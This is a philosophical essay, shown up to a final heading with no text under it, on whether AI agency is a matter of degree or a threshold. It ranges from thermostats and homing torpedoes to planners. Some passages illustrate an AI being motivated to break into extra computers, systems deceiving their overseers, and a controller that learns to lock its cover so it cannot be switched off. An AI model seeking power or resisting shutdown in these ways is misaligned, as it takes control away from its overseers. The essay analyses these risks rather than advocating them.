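# Goal-directedness from thermostats to interceptors to planners: a matter of degree or a threshold?

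## What it means to call agency a matter of degree or a threshold

In artificial intelligence research, agency is roughly the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Researchers disagree about which machines have it. This matters in AI safety, where one practical question is whether an AI system can defend people against other AI systems without becoming an agent. A warship's automatic gun seems to be an encouraging precedent. It picks out an incoming missile by radar, aims and fires without a sailor pulling a trigger, but only within an engagement envelope, the set of targets, places, times and conditions within which a weapon may fire. Nobody expects the gun to form its own plans. If a defence against hostile AI could work the same way, it would remove one large worry about handing protection over to machines.

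Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system's behaviour tends to bring about a particular state across varied circumstances. The gun has some, and so does a thermostat. If someone opens a window in winter, the thermostat runs the boiler until the room is warm again. It does this by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the target state drives the correction. A chess program steers towards checkmate against many different opponents, and a language-model agent may rewrite a broken program until it passes its tests. The dispute is over what separates these systems.

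On the degree view, agency comes in amounts, with no point at which it begins. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) start with a motion-sensitive light switch, which has only the most basic form of agency, and move on to systems with more. A sponge larva swims towards light and finds a spot on a reef to anchor. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of the room and starts itself when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that the larva and the vacuum cleaner have some claim to be called agents, as long as we keep their limits in mind. The degree view is attractive for defence because it lets engineers aim for a moderate amount of agency. They might build a bounded agent, a system that pursues a goal only within fixed limits on task, time, resources and permitted actions.

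On the threshold view, the kind of agency that matters begins only when a system has certain capacities, usually long-horizon planning and self-modelling. A planning horizon is how far ahead a system compares the consequences of its possible actions. This comparison requires a world model, an internal representation that predicts the results of actions. A self-model is the part of the world model that represents the system itself, such as its situation, its abilities and whether it can be switched off. A system with all of these can develop instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve another goal. Examples are staying switched on and gaining resources. How much harm follows depends on the system's affordances, meaning the actions open to it and the reach of their effects. A thermostat lacks these capacities, however well it regulates temperature. *Agency cannot be a purely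 quantum phenomenon* (2025), a paper about quantum theories of mind and free will, likewise reserves the word "agency" for deliberation that uses a world model. If the threshold view is right, the gun's record is poor evidence about planners, because the gun lacks the capacities that make planners worrying.

### Three senses of "threshold"

The word "threshold" can mean three different things here, and an argument that works against one of them may leave the other two alone.

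A threshold can mean the point above which people apply the word "agent". That point is partly a matter of choice. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where an observer draws its boundary and what the observer takes its goal to be, so the answer can change without any change in the thermostat's behavior.

Current definitions of an agent don't agree on a threshold. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition. One 2026 textbook in their survey requires perception, autonomous decisions and "network optimization". A research article from the same year requires systems to complete specific tasks and communicate with other agents. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic includes only systems in which a language model directs its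 own process and use of tools. Older definitions vary just as much. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collected seven, among them Russell and Norvig's from 1995, under which anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them is an agent, including a thermostat. A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues excludes the thermostat because it requires progress towards goals over an extended period through behaviour that nobody specified in advance. The ship's gun is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition, arguably under OpenAI's, and certainly not under Anthropic's. The gun itself is the same in each case, so whether a defensive system meets one of these definitions doesn't establish whether it is safe.

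A threshold can also be the point where a new internal mechanism appears. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) look for such a point in living things. They note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable or recurrent ways, so stability alone is not enough to establish agency. On their account, agency begins when an organism anticipates, meaning that something inside it adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in light of possible futures. Their theory concerns organisms that rebuild themselves, and extending it to software would take further argument. But software controllers can differ in a comparable way. One controller subtracts the measured temperature from the desired one and acts on the result. Another simulates ten courses of action, scores the outcomes and picks the best. Tuning the first controller will not give it the second's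 machinery for simulating and comparing outcomes.

Lastly, a threshold can lie in the risk, which may rise steeply over a short stretch while the underlying quantity rises smoothly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), gives the example of an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task. Hacking into extra computers might help in principle, but there may be no time for it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the break-in takes three hours, during which no other work gets done, and doubles the speed of the work afterwards. A task of *T* hours then takes 3 + *T*/2 hours, which is less than *T* only if *T* is greater than six. On a five-hour task the break-in wastes time. On a seven-hour task it saves half an hour, and on a hundred-hour task it saves forty-seven hours. As task length increases smoothly, a motive to break in appears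 at six hours. Carlsmith notes that the time horizon needed depends on how fast an AI can acquire and use power, so this threshold can move. If the break-in takes one hour, the motive appears at two. Even with a motive, the AI would also have to weigh the chance of failure and any inhibitions it has about breaking in.

Nobody can name the exact step between thermostat and planner at which agency starts. This counts against a sharp natural boundary for the word "agent", but a new mechanism or a steep rise in risk could still appear along the way. Water in a kettle warms gradually, yet near 100°C bubbles of vapour start to form throughout the liquid, which does not happen at 60°C. Daylight also fades gradually. Nobody can say at which minute night begins, and the astronomers' rule for the end of civil twilight (the sun six degrees below the horizon) is a convention, but a driver without headlamps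 is fairly safe when dusk begins and in real danger by the time it ends.

The two views can also be combined. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets a minimum of five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a capacity to weigh what matters at the moment. A system that lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is. Above that minimum, agency is a matter of degree.

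Agreeing on the conditions for agency also doesn't settle whether meeting them partly is enough. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium of philosophers and AI researchers at which two speakers started from nearly the same three conditions: a system must be distinct from its environment, be able to influence it, and have outcomes that matter to it. Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning (training by reward), concluded that current AI systems meet the conditions to a limited extent and so have varying degrees of agency-like capacities. The philosopher Xabier Barandiaran concluded that organisms meet them, because they actively maintain themselves, and that current AI may be intelligent without having agency. A third speaker, Jeff Sebo, suggested dropping the question of whether AI systems are "really" agents and asking which capacities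 matter for the problem at hand. That seems the better course for the problem of defence, and it requires a list of capacities.

### Dung's five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung describes a system by its position on five dimensions, which together make up its agency profile.

| Dimension | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation | Works out the expected value of actions from what they would lead to |
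| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour without a prompt | Relies mainly on what it has learned and can develop new goals |
| Efficacy | Controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises | Acts on the physical world with no human help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching later ones | Makes and follows coherent plans over long periods |
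| Intentionality | Has belief-like states that it combines freely and revises on new evidence | Reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them |

At the lower end of goal-directedness, Dung requires only that talk of goals help predict the system's behavior, an approach he takes from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Bacteria and chess engines qualify, but a pocket calculator doesn't because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state.

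The upper end requires what psychologists call goal-directed control, in which a system represents outcomes and their values separately from the actions that produce them. In habitual control, a system has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, without representing the results that made them work. Psychologists tell the two apart in animals by making a reward unattractive after training. An animal under goal-directed control then stops working for the reward, while one under habitual control continues for a while. So an account that treats agency as a matter of degree still includes a change of mechanism partway along its first dimension.

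Dung counts sensitivity to instrumental value as planning only if the system learned it. So a device does not count as planning if its engineers wrote out every step it takes, even if the sequence is long and clever.

A profile need not yield a single ranking. For Dung, system A has more agency than system B, without qualification, only if A scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. In many pairs, neither system meets that test. The ship's gun scores higher on efficacy than a text-only chatbot because it destroys a missile itself, while the chatbot's text changes nothing in the world until someone acts on it. The chatbot does nothing until someone types a prompt, but it scores higher on planning because it can draft a month's work in sensible order. Which of them is "more of an agent" depends on the purpose of the comparison. Weighting the dimensions and adding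 up the scores would produce a ranking, but the weights would have to come from that purpose. For the danger that an AI seeks power, Dung thinks goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy and planning all matter, and leaves the role of intentionality open.

Dung's account does set a threshold for calling a system an agent, though a very low one. A robot that picks its movements at random might start itself and knock things over, but without any goal its independence serves no purpose. Dung therefore requires minimal goal-directedness for a system to score on any other dimension, and a system without it is not an agent at all.

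Other researchers divide agency into different dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent use environmental interaction, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence (keeping memory, context and intent consistent over time). Dung's list suits a comparison of weapons with planners because it separates planning from the power to act, but it has no entry for a self-model. The closest entry is reflection on one's reasons, but a system that doesn't reflect on its reasons could still represent the fact that its operators can switch it off. Since the threshold view relies heavily on self-modelling, anyone using the profile has to assess self-modelling separately.

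### What a stable middle region would have to be

If agency is a matter of degree, a system can have an intermediate amount of it, but that doesn't mean it will stay there. A defensive AI would count as stable at an intermediate level only if it did its job well, if it stayed within its limits under pressure, and if its owners did not soon replace it with something less limited.

A defender has to do its job well against a capable opponent, and more agency won't always help. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a hostile AI that secretly prepares and releases a contagious, lethal virus. Friendly AIs might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacture would still take months or years. If a bounded defender failed in this case, its bounds would not be the reason. A failure would show the need for more agency if a longer planning horizon or wider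 permissions would have prevented it.

A system can stay within limits for different reasons. The gun stays on its ship because it cannot represent being anywhere else. A capable software agent may stay inside a network because its operators have closed off the other routes, which Carlsmith calls option control, or because training has left it with no inclination to leave, which Carlsmith calls motivation control. Carlsmith expects most practical safety to come from a mixture of the two. All three arrangements fit the definition of a bounded agent, but pressure affects them differently. A clever adversary or an unexpected situation may open a route that the operators thought they had closed, or bring out a motive that never showed in training, but it will not give the gun a world model. Dung adds a related warning that systems scoring low on autonomy and efficacy might deceive the people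 they depend on, or find ways over time to become more autonomous and efficacious.

As for replacement, several authors expect steady pressure towards more agency. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) holds that tools naturally evolve into agents, because complex real-world tasks require autonomous optimisation under uncertainty. Chai and Railton argue more specifically that systems learn by acting, so a system with more scope to act gets more feedback. They cite the game-playing program AlphaZero, which grew stronger as its developers removed human input. They also point to driverless taxis, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every manoeuvre and dangerous if the car had to consult someone before braking.

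These are reasons to expect a pull, but it may have limits. The taxi needs freedom to decide what to do over the next few seconds and which route to take across town, but it doesn't need a five-year plan. Carlsmith thinks people can probably get a great deal of useful intellectual work from AIs that lack the dangerous combination of capacities, and he sees no strong commercial case for systems that optimise over unlimited time. He still expects systems with that combination, or something close to it, to be the default, partly because some jobs take years (he mentions helping a company grow over five years) and partly because training can produce such systems unintentionally.

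The requirements also conflict with each other. Tighter permissions and shorter tasks make it easier to keep a system within its limits, but they may reduce its performance somewhat, and an owner who is losing to a less restricted attacker has a reason to loosen them.

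## The thermostat

A room thermostat has so few parts that people can agree completely on how it works and still disagree about whether it is an agent. This makes it a good case for finding out what they disagree about.

### The loop in numbers

A thermostat might have a set point of 20°C and a switching band of one degree on either side. Inside it, a strip of two metals bends as its temperature changes. When the strip cools below 19°C, it closes an electrical contact and the heater comes on. When it warms above 21°C, the contact opens and the heater goes off. Between those temperatures, the device leaves the heater as it was. Without the band, the heater would switch on and off every time a draught moved the air past 20°C. The heater warms the room, which warms the strip, and the comparison repeats.

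To see what the loop achieves, suppose it is 5°C outside. The room cools at an hourly rate of a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, so at 20°C it loses 1.5 degrees an hour. The heater adds 4 degrees an hour, for a net gain of 2.5. Opening the window a little doubles the rate of heat loss, and opening it wide triples it.

| Situation | Heater on for | Heater off for | Room temperature |
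|---|---|---|---|
| Window shut | 48 minutes | 80 minutes | 19 to 21°C |
| Window ajar | 2 hours | 40 minutes | 19 to 21°C |
| Window wide open | All the time | Never | Settles near 18.3°C |
| Wire to the heater cut | Never | All the time | Falls towards 5°C |
| Lamp warms the sensor by 8 degrees | 36 minutes | Nearly 3 hours | 11 to 13°C |

With the window ajar, the heater runs 75% of the time instead of 37.5%, and the room stays within the band. No part of the device represents a window. A colder night would cause the same kind of correction, because the thermostat responds to the temperature, whatever has changed it. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow built a definition of purpose on this kind of feedback in 1943. With the window wide open, the thermostat still switches correctly, but the heater is too weak. At 18.3°C the room loses heat as fast as the heater supplies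 it.

A cut wire defeats the thermostat more thoroughly. The contact closes at 19°C and stays closed while the room keeps cooling. The thermostat cannot detect that no heat has arrived, and it has no other way to warm the room.

The lamp causes a stranger failure, since every part works. The thermostat still keeps its strip between 19 and 21°C, but the people in the room shiver at 12°C. A match held to the sensor has a similar effect while it burns. An observer could therefore describe the thermostat's goal as a warm room or as a warm strip, and on an ordinary day both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

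### Three beliefs and a goal

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that a thermostat with this same one-degree band can have beliefs. He ascribed three to it: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat was on.

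On his account, ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible, and new ones should come from observation or follow from old ones. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. Ascribing fewer beliefs is better, so a stone, which never does anything, gets none. The thermostat meets these conditions.

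McCarthy conceded that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and he claimed that thermostats have them partly to provoke. He saw a modest benefit in the language, because "it believes the room is too cold" applies to thermostats regardless of how they measure temperature. It can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his own house got too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had signalled for the hot water to stop, but a valve had stuck.

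The stuck valve is the same kind of failure as the cut wire, and McCarthy saw no reason to say the system knew that its signal had failed. He imagined a better system that would check whether its actions had worked, report failures, adapt to them, and know much more about the house and "its own state of health". Knowledge of its own health would be the beginning of a self-model. McCarthy wanted such a system because plumbers were getting expensive and microcomputers cheap.

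In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy (1983) later compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Nobody needs a number system to count a single object, but including zero and one makes the system easier to understand. The comparison suggests a scale with the thermostat near the bottom. But he also wanted to consider mental qualities separately, and some of them look more like yes-or-no matters. For example, his thermostat doesn't know that it is a thermostat, and a finer temperature scale would not give it that knowledge.

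### Dennett's enriched thermostat

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. People can take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics. They can take the design stance and assume that the thing will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. Or they can take the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system is a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in quantity, and that there is nothing more to being one. A lectern doesn't qualify, because treating it as an agent that wants to stay where it is only yields the prediction that it will stay there, which everyone could already make.

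The thermostat barely counts as having beliefs. Dennett grants it perhaps half a dozen, then removes most of their content because the device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so we can say only that it "believes" some unspecified thing is too much one way or the other.

He then gives the thermostat an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and some geography, from which it can conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It chooses the boiler fuel, buys it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do. A machine that shops for heating oil and looks for shivering people would be no use on a train. Eventually only one interpretation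 of its internal states is workable in practice, though others remain possible in principle, and people say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. He writes that there is "no magic moment" in this progression at which real internal representation begins.

The ascription also becomes harder to do without. An engineer can predict the plain thermostat from its strip and its contact, but in practice has no hope of predicting whether the enriched one will order oil today without considering what it has learned about prices and the weather. Dennett argues that adopting the stance is a choice, but whether it works is a fact about the system and not only about human limits. He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They could foresee the exact finger motions of a stockbroker placing an order and still miss that countless other motions would have placed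 the same order.

This argument makes a good case against one kind of threshold, a point at which internal states start to be about something. If what a state is about depends on how tightly the device's connections tie it to one environment, and connections can be added one at a time, then no single connection marks that point. Anyone who thinks belief requires more than predictability will reject the premise, but the conclusion follows from it.

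The enrichment argument supports much less about planning than about meaning. A second thermometer would give the device more of what it already has, but concluding that it is cold from "this is Winnipeg" and "it is December" takes machinery for combining stored facts, and choosing a dealer takes a comparison of purchases that nobody has made yet. Dennett mentions each of these abilities only briefly, though each would require a new mechanism. He does say that a general visual system would require vast internal complications, and that ten per cent more inputs, or more words to recognise, tends to raise a system's internal complexity by orders of magnitude. He therefore thinks brains must use some compact principles of representation, perhaps resembling a language. That would be a change of mechanism somewhere between thermostat and human. So the enrichment argument rules out a threshold for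 meaning, if one accepts its premise, but leaves open whether there is one for planning.

The intentional stance is a poor test for planning. *Agents and Devices* (2018) explains that the thermostat is a borderline case because a mechanical description, "if it is colder than the setting, start heating", is about as simple as a goal-based one, "keep it near the setting". The paper then considers the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win" takes four words. The intentional stance therefore suits the network very well, even though the network plays at a high level just by reacting to the current board, without searching ahead.

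*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter standard for ascribing goals, a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours, but saying that the animal wants food does. The thermostat does badly by this standard because one bending strip explains every switch it makes.

### Whose reason is it?

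The philosopher John Searle thought McCarthy's claim absurd. He held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He argued that real beliefs have content and can be strong or weak, nervous or secure. A theory that allows a piece of metal on the wall to have them can't distinguish minds from livers. He thought people say that a thermostat perceives the temperature because tools extend their users' purposes, so people describe tools with words they use for themselves.

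McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) denied that every telephone and light switch has beliefs. It argued that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, a child who is told that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot can work out that the furnace will shut off.

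McCarthy and Searle are partly addressing different questions, since McCarthy defends a way of describing machines and Searle denies a fact about them. Searle also admitted that he gave no argument for his starting point. His objection to the thermostat having beliefs doesn't show that it isn't goal-directed, because it brings rooms back to 20°C in varied circumstances whether or not it believes anything. Searle's remark about tools is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the purpose belongs to whoever made or bought the device.

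The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more exact account of what the thermostat lacks. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* sets out his view that beliefs and desires together are the reasons for behaviour. The belief's function is to indicate the conditions in which the behaviour will follow, given the desire. The thermostat's strip resembles a belief in that its function is to indicate room temperature and its bending causes the switching. Because it has that function, it can indicate the wrong temperature, for example when a match heats it. But the strip has this role because an engineer who knew what it indicated connected it to the contact, so the reason for heating the room is the engineer's.

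The thermostat can be compared with a rat that gets food from a lever only when a light is on. At first the light doesn't affect how often the rat presses. Because pressing brings food when the light is on, the brain state that registers the light gradually comes to control the pressing. That state now causes the behaviour because of what it indicates, and no engineer arranged this. Dretske would say that the rat has a reason of its own for pressing.

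This test has awkward consequences. It excludes reflexes that evolved rather than being learned. It also depends on history, so if one machine learned a control program and another received a copy, the first could pass and the second fail, even though they would behave identically from then on. Ownership of reasons may matter for praise and blame, but someone worried about what a machine will do next has equal cause to worry about the copy.

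### A threshold at learning

Many computer programs learn, so Dretske's test admits a lot of them. Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, considers supervised and reinforcement learning. A supervised learner adjusts itself to match the right answers on a set of examples. A reinforcement learner tries actions and adjusts itself according to the rewards that follow. Both satisfy Dretske's criteria, because both learn to produce particular outputs for particular inputs. Butlin counts only reinforcement learners as agents, because they are sensitive to the instrumental value of their outputs, which means they exploit how their current outputs affect their later inputs. A program learning to label photographs can't do this, since calling one picture a cat doesn't change the next picture.

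A heating controller can learn to act for the sake of a later benefit without having a world model. Suppose someone gets up at seven each morning. Heating at six loses the controller one point for fuel and benefits no one at the time, but a warm room at seven earns it three points. The controller begins by choosing at random whether to heat at six or wait, and it keeps a table of the average total that followed each choice. After a few weeks, the table holds about 2 for heating at six and 0 for waiting, so the controller heats at six. The table contains nothing about boilers or sleepers, and the controller compares the two stored numbers without simulating either morning.

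An ordinary thermostat and the learning controller would behave differently if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. At 19°C the thermostat would turn the heater on, the room would get colder, and the thermostat would leave it on. The learning controller's average for "heating" would fall below zero, and it would stop turning the heater on. *Discovering Agents* does not count the thermostat as an agent because it doesn't adapt to the change. The paper adds that the verdict depends on whether one includes the process that created the system. An engineer who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its engineer together do adapt. This is similar to Dretske's point about the designer.

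So the mechanism changes with learning, at a level well below planning. Butlin leaves room for a further change, since elsewhere he reserves a richer form of agency, acting for reasons, for reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead.

The lower threshold also matters for safety, because not all the danger comes from planning. Suppose the heating controller can lock its own cover, and that during training it received no reward on mornings when someone had switched it off. If locking the cover happened to prevent this, the controller could learn to lock it. It would then protect its own operation without representing itself or planning anything. It could not devise such a trick before any reward had taught it, though a planner with a self-model might.

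### Where recent authors put it

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook calls the thermostat a simple reflex agent, the lowest of several types of agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* describes the others. A model-based reflex agent, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that tracks where it has been, also keeps an internal record. A goal-based agent, such as a robot taxi looking for a route that arrives on time, is the first type to compare the future outcomes of possible actions. A utility-based agent also trades off time, cost and comfort, and a learning agent is a separate type.

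*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by how they turn an input *I* into an output *R*, ignoring noise. In Class I, *R* = *αI*, where the multiplier *α* may drift over time but doesn't depend on the input. In Class II, *R* = *T*[*I*], where *T* is a fixed rule that can reshape the input and may involve memory. In Class III, the rule itself changes, and the next rule is a function of the present rule and the present output. Agency requires at least Class III, but Class III doesn't guarantee it.

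Kagan and colleagues put the thermostat in Class I, with the memoryless systems. That looks wrong for a thermostat with a switching band. At 20°C its heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 19°C or 21°C, so the device carries one bit of memory. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat this sort of dependence on the past as a mark of memory, and they list "bang-bang" (on/off) thermostats under Class II. The thermostat they simulate is odd because it switches on and off on a fixed timetable, regardless of its input. Still, correcting the classification moves the thermostat up only one class, since its switching rule never changes.

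Class III is also fairly easy to meet. Kagan and colleagues illustrate it with an electronic component that adjusts its own sensitivity and offset to keep its long-run activity near a target. They say this involves no learning. The component applies negative feedback to itself, much as a thermostat applies it to a room, so their necessary condition for agency lies below Butlin's threshold.

Dias Ferreira puts the thermostat below the five-element minimum for agency because it only reacts. Most obviously, it can't weigh what matters at the moment. It follows a rule based on a category that someone fixed in advance, without taking in the whole situation. A thermostat set to 20°C will heat an empty house during a fuel shortage exactly as it would heat a nursery. Requiring this ability makes sense for Dias Ferreira's main subject, personal assistants that must decide when to interrupt their users.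 It is less obvious that a machine needs it before its pursuit of a goal can do harm.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello (2025) unusually counts the thermostat as goal-directed but not language models. Feedback may explain the distinction. A thermostat's output changes its next input, which it then acts on. A language model that writes one answer and stops gets no feedback on that answer's effects. But if the same model runs a program, reads the error message and tries again, it also has a feedback loop, so a test based on feedback would have to count it as goal-directed.

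## The target-seeking torpedo and the 1943 theory of purpose

Like a thermostat, a torpedo that homes on a ship uses negative feedback, turning to reduce the error in its heading. Because the ship keeps moving, the torpedo has to keep correcting until it hits. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, chose such a torpedo as their example of a machine that is purposeful in itself. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Their seven-page paper grew out of an attempt to shoot down bombers. It put machines, animals and people on one scale and helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

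### The anti-aircraft predictor

A heavy anti-aircraft shell could take twenty seconds to reach its target. In that time a bomber flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres, so gunners had to aim at where the plane would be. The obvious way to estimate how far it will move is to multiply its present velocity by the shell's flight time, but this can be inaccurate because pilots don't fly perfectly straight, the air is bumpy and tracking instruments make errors. An error of two metres a second in the measured speed puts the shell forty metres off, roughly the farthest Wiener would count a burst as a hit.

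Wiener's *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control* (1942) reports on two years of work on this problem for the American government. His first design predicted straight flight well but overshot enormously whenever the plane changed course. Making it steadier made it less accurate, so he looked for the compromise with the smallest average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. He chose this measure because it made the mathematics workable, although he knew it had faults. It treats a miss by a mile as far worse than a miss by a hundred yards, though both waste the shell. His method measured how a plane's movements at one moment correlate with its movements some seconds earlier, and used those correlations to weight its recent positions.

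To test the idea, Bigelow built an apparatus to simulate the pilot. Clockwork moved a spot of light across a wall, and an operator tried to keep a second spot on top of it. Nobody could do this accurately, because the control had a misleading feel and set the second spot's speed rather than its position. Using recordings of earlier runs, the apparatus predicted the operator's erratic tracking quite well.

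Real aircraft were harder to predict. Wiener tested his statistical method on two flights recorded at Camp Davis in North Carolina, comparing it with a simple rule that aims ahead of the plane by twice the distance it moved in the last ten seconds. In the final comparison, the simple rule scored 22 hits on the first flight and 55 on the second, while Wiener's method scored 23 and 49. He concluded that his method brought no practical improvement, mainly because a plane has too much chance to change its path in twenty seconds. He thought deliberate evasive flying at high altitude was not worth trying to predict.

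The theory of purpose came out of this failure. Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, recount that the machine could predict only a couple of seconds ahead, but that officials who saw it found even those predictions uncanny. The calculation made no distinction between pilot and plane. If the plane rocked from side to side every two seconds, the prediction would be the same whether the cause was a design fault, a clumsy pilot or the wind. Wiener came to treat his own side's gunner in the same way, since a gunner also has measurable delays. He soon wondered whether intention is anything more than self-correcting movement towards a goal. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits Rosenblueth's thinking with extending the idea to animals and humans.

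### From passive objects to archers

Rosenblueth and colleagues considered only what an object does to its surroundings and how outside events change it, not its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. This covers nearly everything, so they narrowed it through a series of divisions.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first separates active behaviour from passive. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown object is passive because its energy comes from the thrower. A soaring bird is also passive, because the energy it uses to steer remains in the air around it.

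They then divided active behaviour into purposeful and random. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with something else. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have no goal. A clock has a use and moves in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any final position. People use guns for definite purposes, but a gun that does not correct its own fire will fire just as well at random. The torpedo is purposeful because seeking a target is part of how it works.

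Rosenblueth and colleagues next divided purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that its eyes probably can't guide it once the strike has begun, so they classed the strike as purposeful but without feedback. The torpedo receives signals from its target all the way. They called such behaviour "teleological", reviving a word that had fallen into disrepute because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. Feedback doesn't require this, because the torpedo turns in response to its current error.

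Feedback can also make an error larger. Suppose a torpedo is ten metres to the left of its line, and its correction carries it to twelve metres right of the line. If it keeps overcorrecting in the same proportion, it will next be 14.4 metres to the left, and the swings will grow until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water, his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth.

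Behaviour with feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba just follows the source it reacts to. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. A bloodhound on a trail doesn't predict, because it can learn places from a scent but not times.

Finally, Rosenblueth and colleagues ranked predictions by order. The cat's prediction is first-order because it covers only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. Rosenblueth and colleagues gave no general rule for counting orders, but their examples suggest that the order rises with the number of linked movements to foresee.

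The scheme doesn't fit all of its own examples. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed prediction as a kind of behaviour with feedback, but one of their examples of prediction is throwing a stone, which nobody can steer after letting go, just as the snake cannot steer its strike. Their examples of purpose without feedback include a machine set to hit a lamp although it cannot sense light, and it is hard to see how that machine differs from an aimed gun. They admitted that each division picks out one feature arbitrarily and that many other classifications were possible.

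### How a graded scale can produce a break

The 1943 paper is a founding text for the degree view because it found no difference in kind between machines and organisms. A little-noticed remark in it complicates this view. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably can't make third- or fourth-order predictions. They suggested that this might partly explain why human behaviour looks discontinuous with that of other mammals, since people may be capable of quite high orders of prediction and other mammals only of low ones.

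A cat chasing a mouse can show how one more order of prediction might produce a break. Say the cat runs at 5 metres a second and the mouse at 3, and they are 8 metres apart when the mouse sets off at right angles to the line between them. A cat that always runs straight at the mouse follows a curved path and catches it after 2.5 seconds, when the mouse has covered 7.5 metres. A cat that heads for the meeting point catches it after 2 seconds, when the mouse has covered 6. The second cat is only half a second faster, but if the mouse's hole is 7 metres along its path, the second cat always catches the mouse in this situation and the first never does. Someone who saw only the results might well think the two cats had quite different minds.

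So an apparent gulf between two creatures doesn't refute the degree view, but nor does it follow that a higher order is just more of the same. The orders go up in whole steps, and Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that an animal's internal organisation sets the highest order it can reach. On this view, sharper eyes alone would not raise a rat's limit. Getting from one order to the next could take new machinery, which is one meaning of "threshold". The suggestion was also a guess, with no experimental evidence to support it.

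The orders of prediction don't measure planning, either. Second-order prediction does add something important, because the stone's path depends on the throw, so the thrower has to foresee a result of their own action. But an archer can predict the flight of an arrow and the path of a deer without comparing shooting the deer with setting a trap for it. A planner makes that comparison, and the 1943 scheme has no place for it. A weapon could therefore rank high on this scale and still lack the capacity that is most important in the threshold view.

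### Taylor's objections

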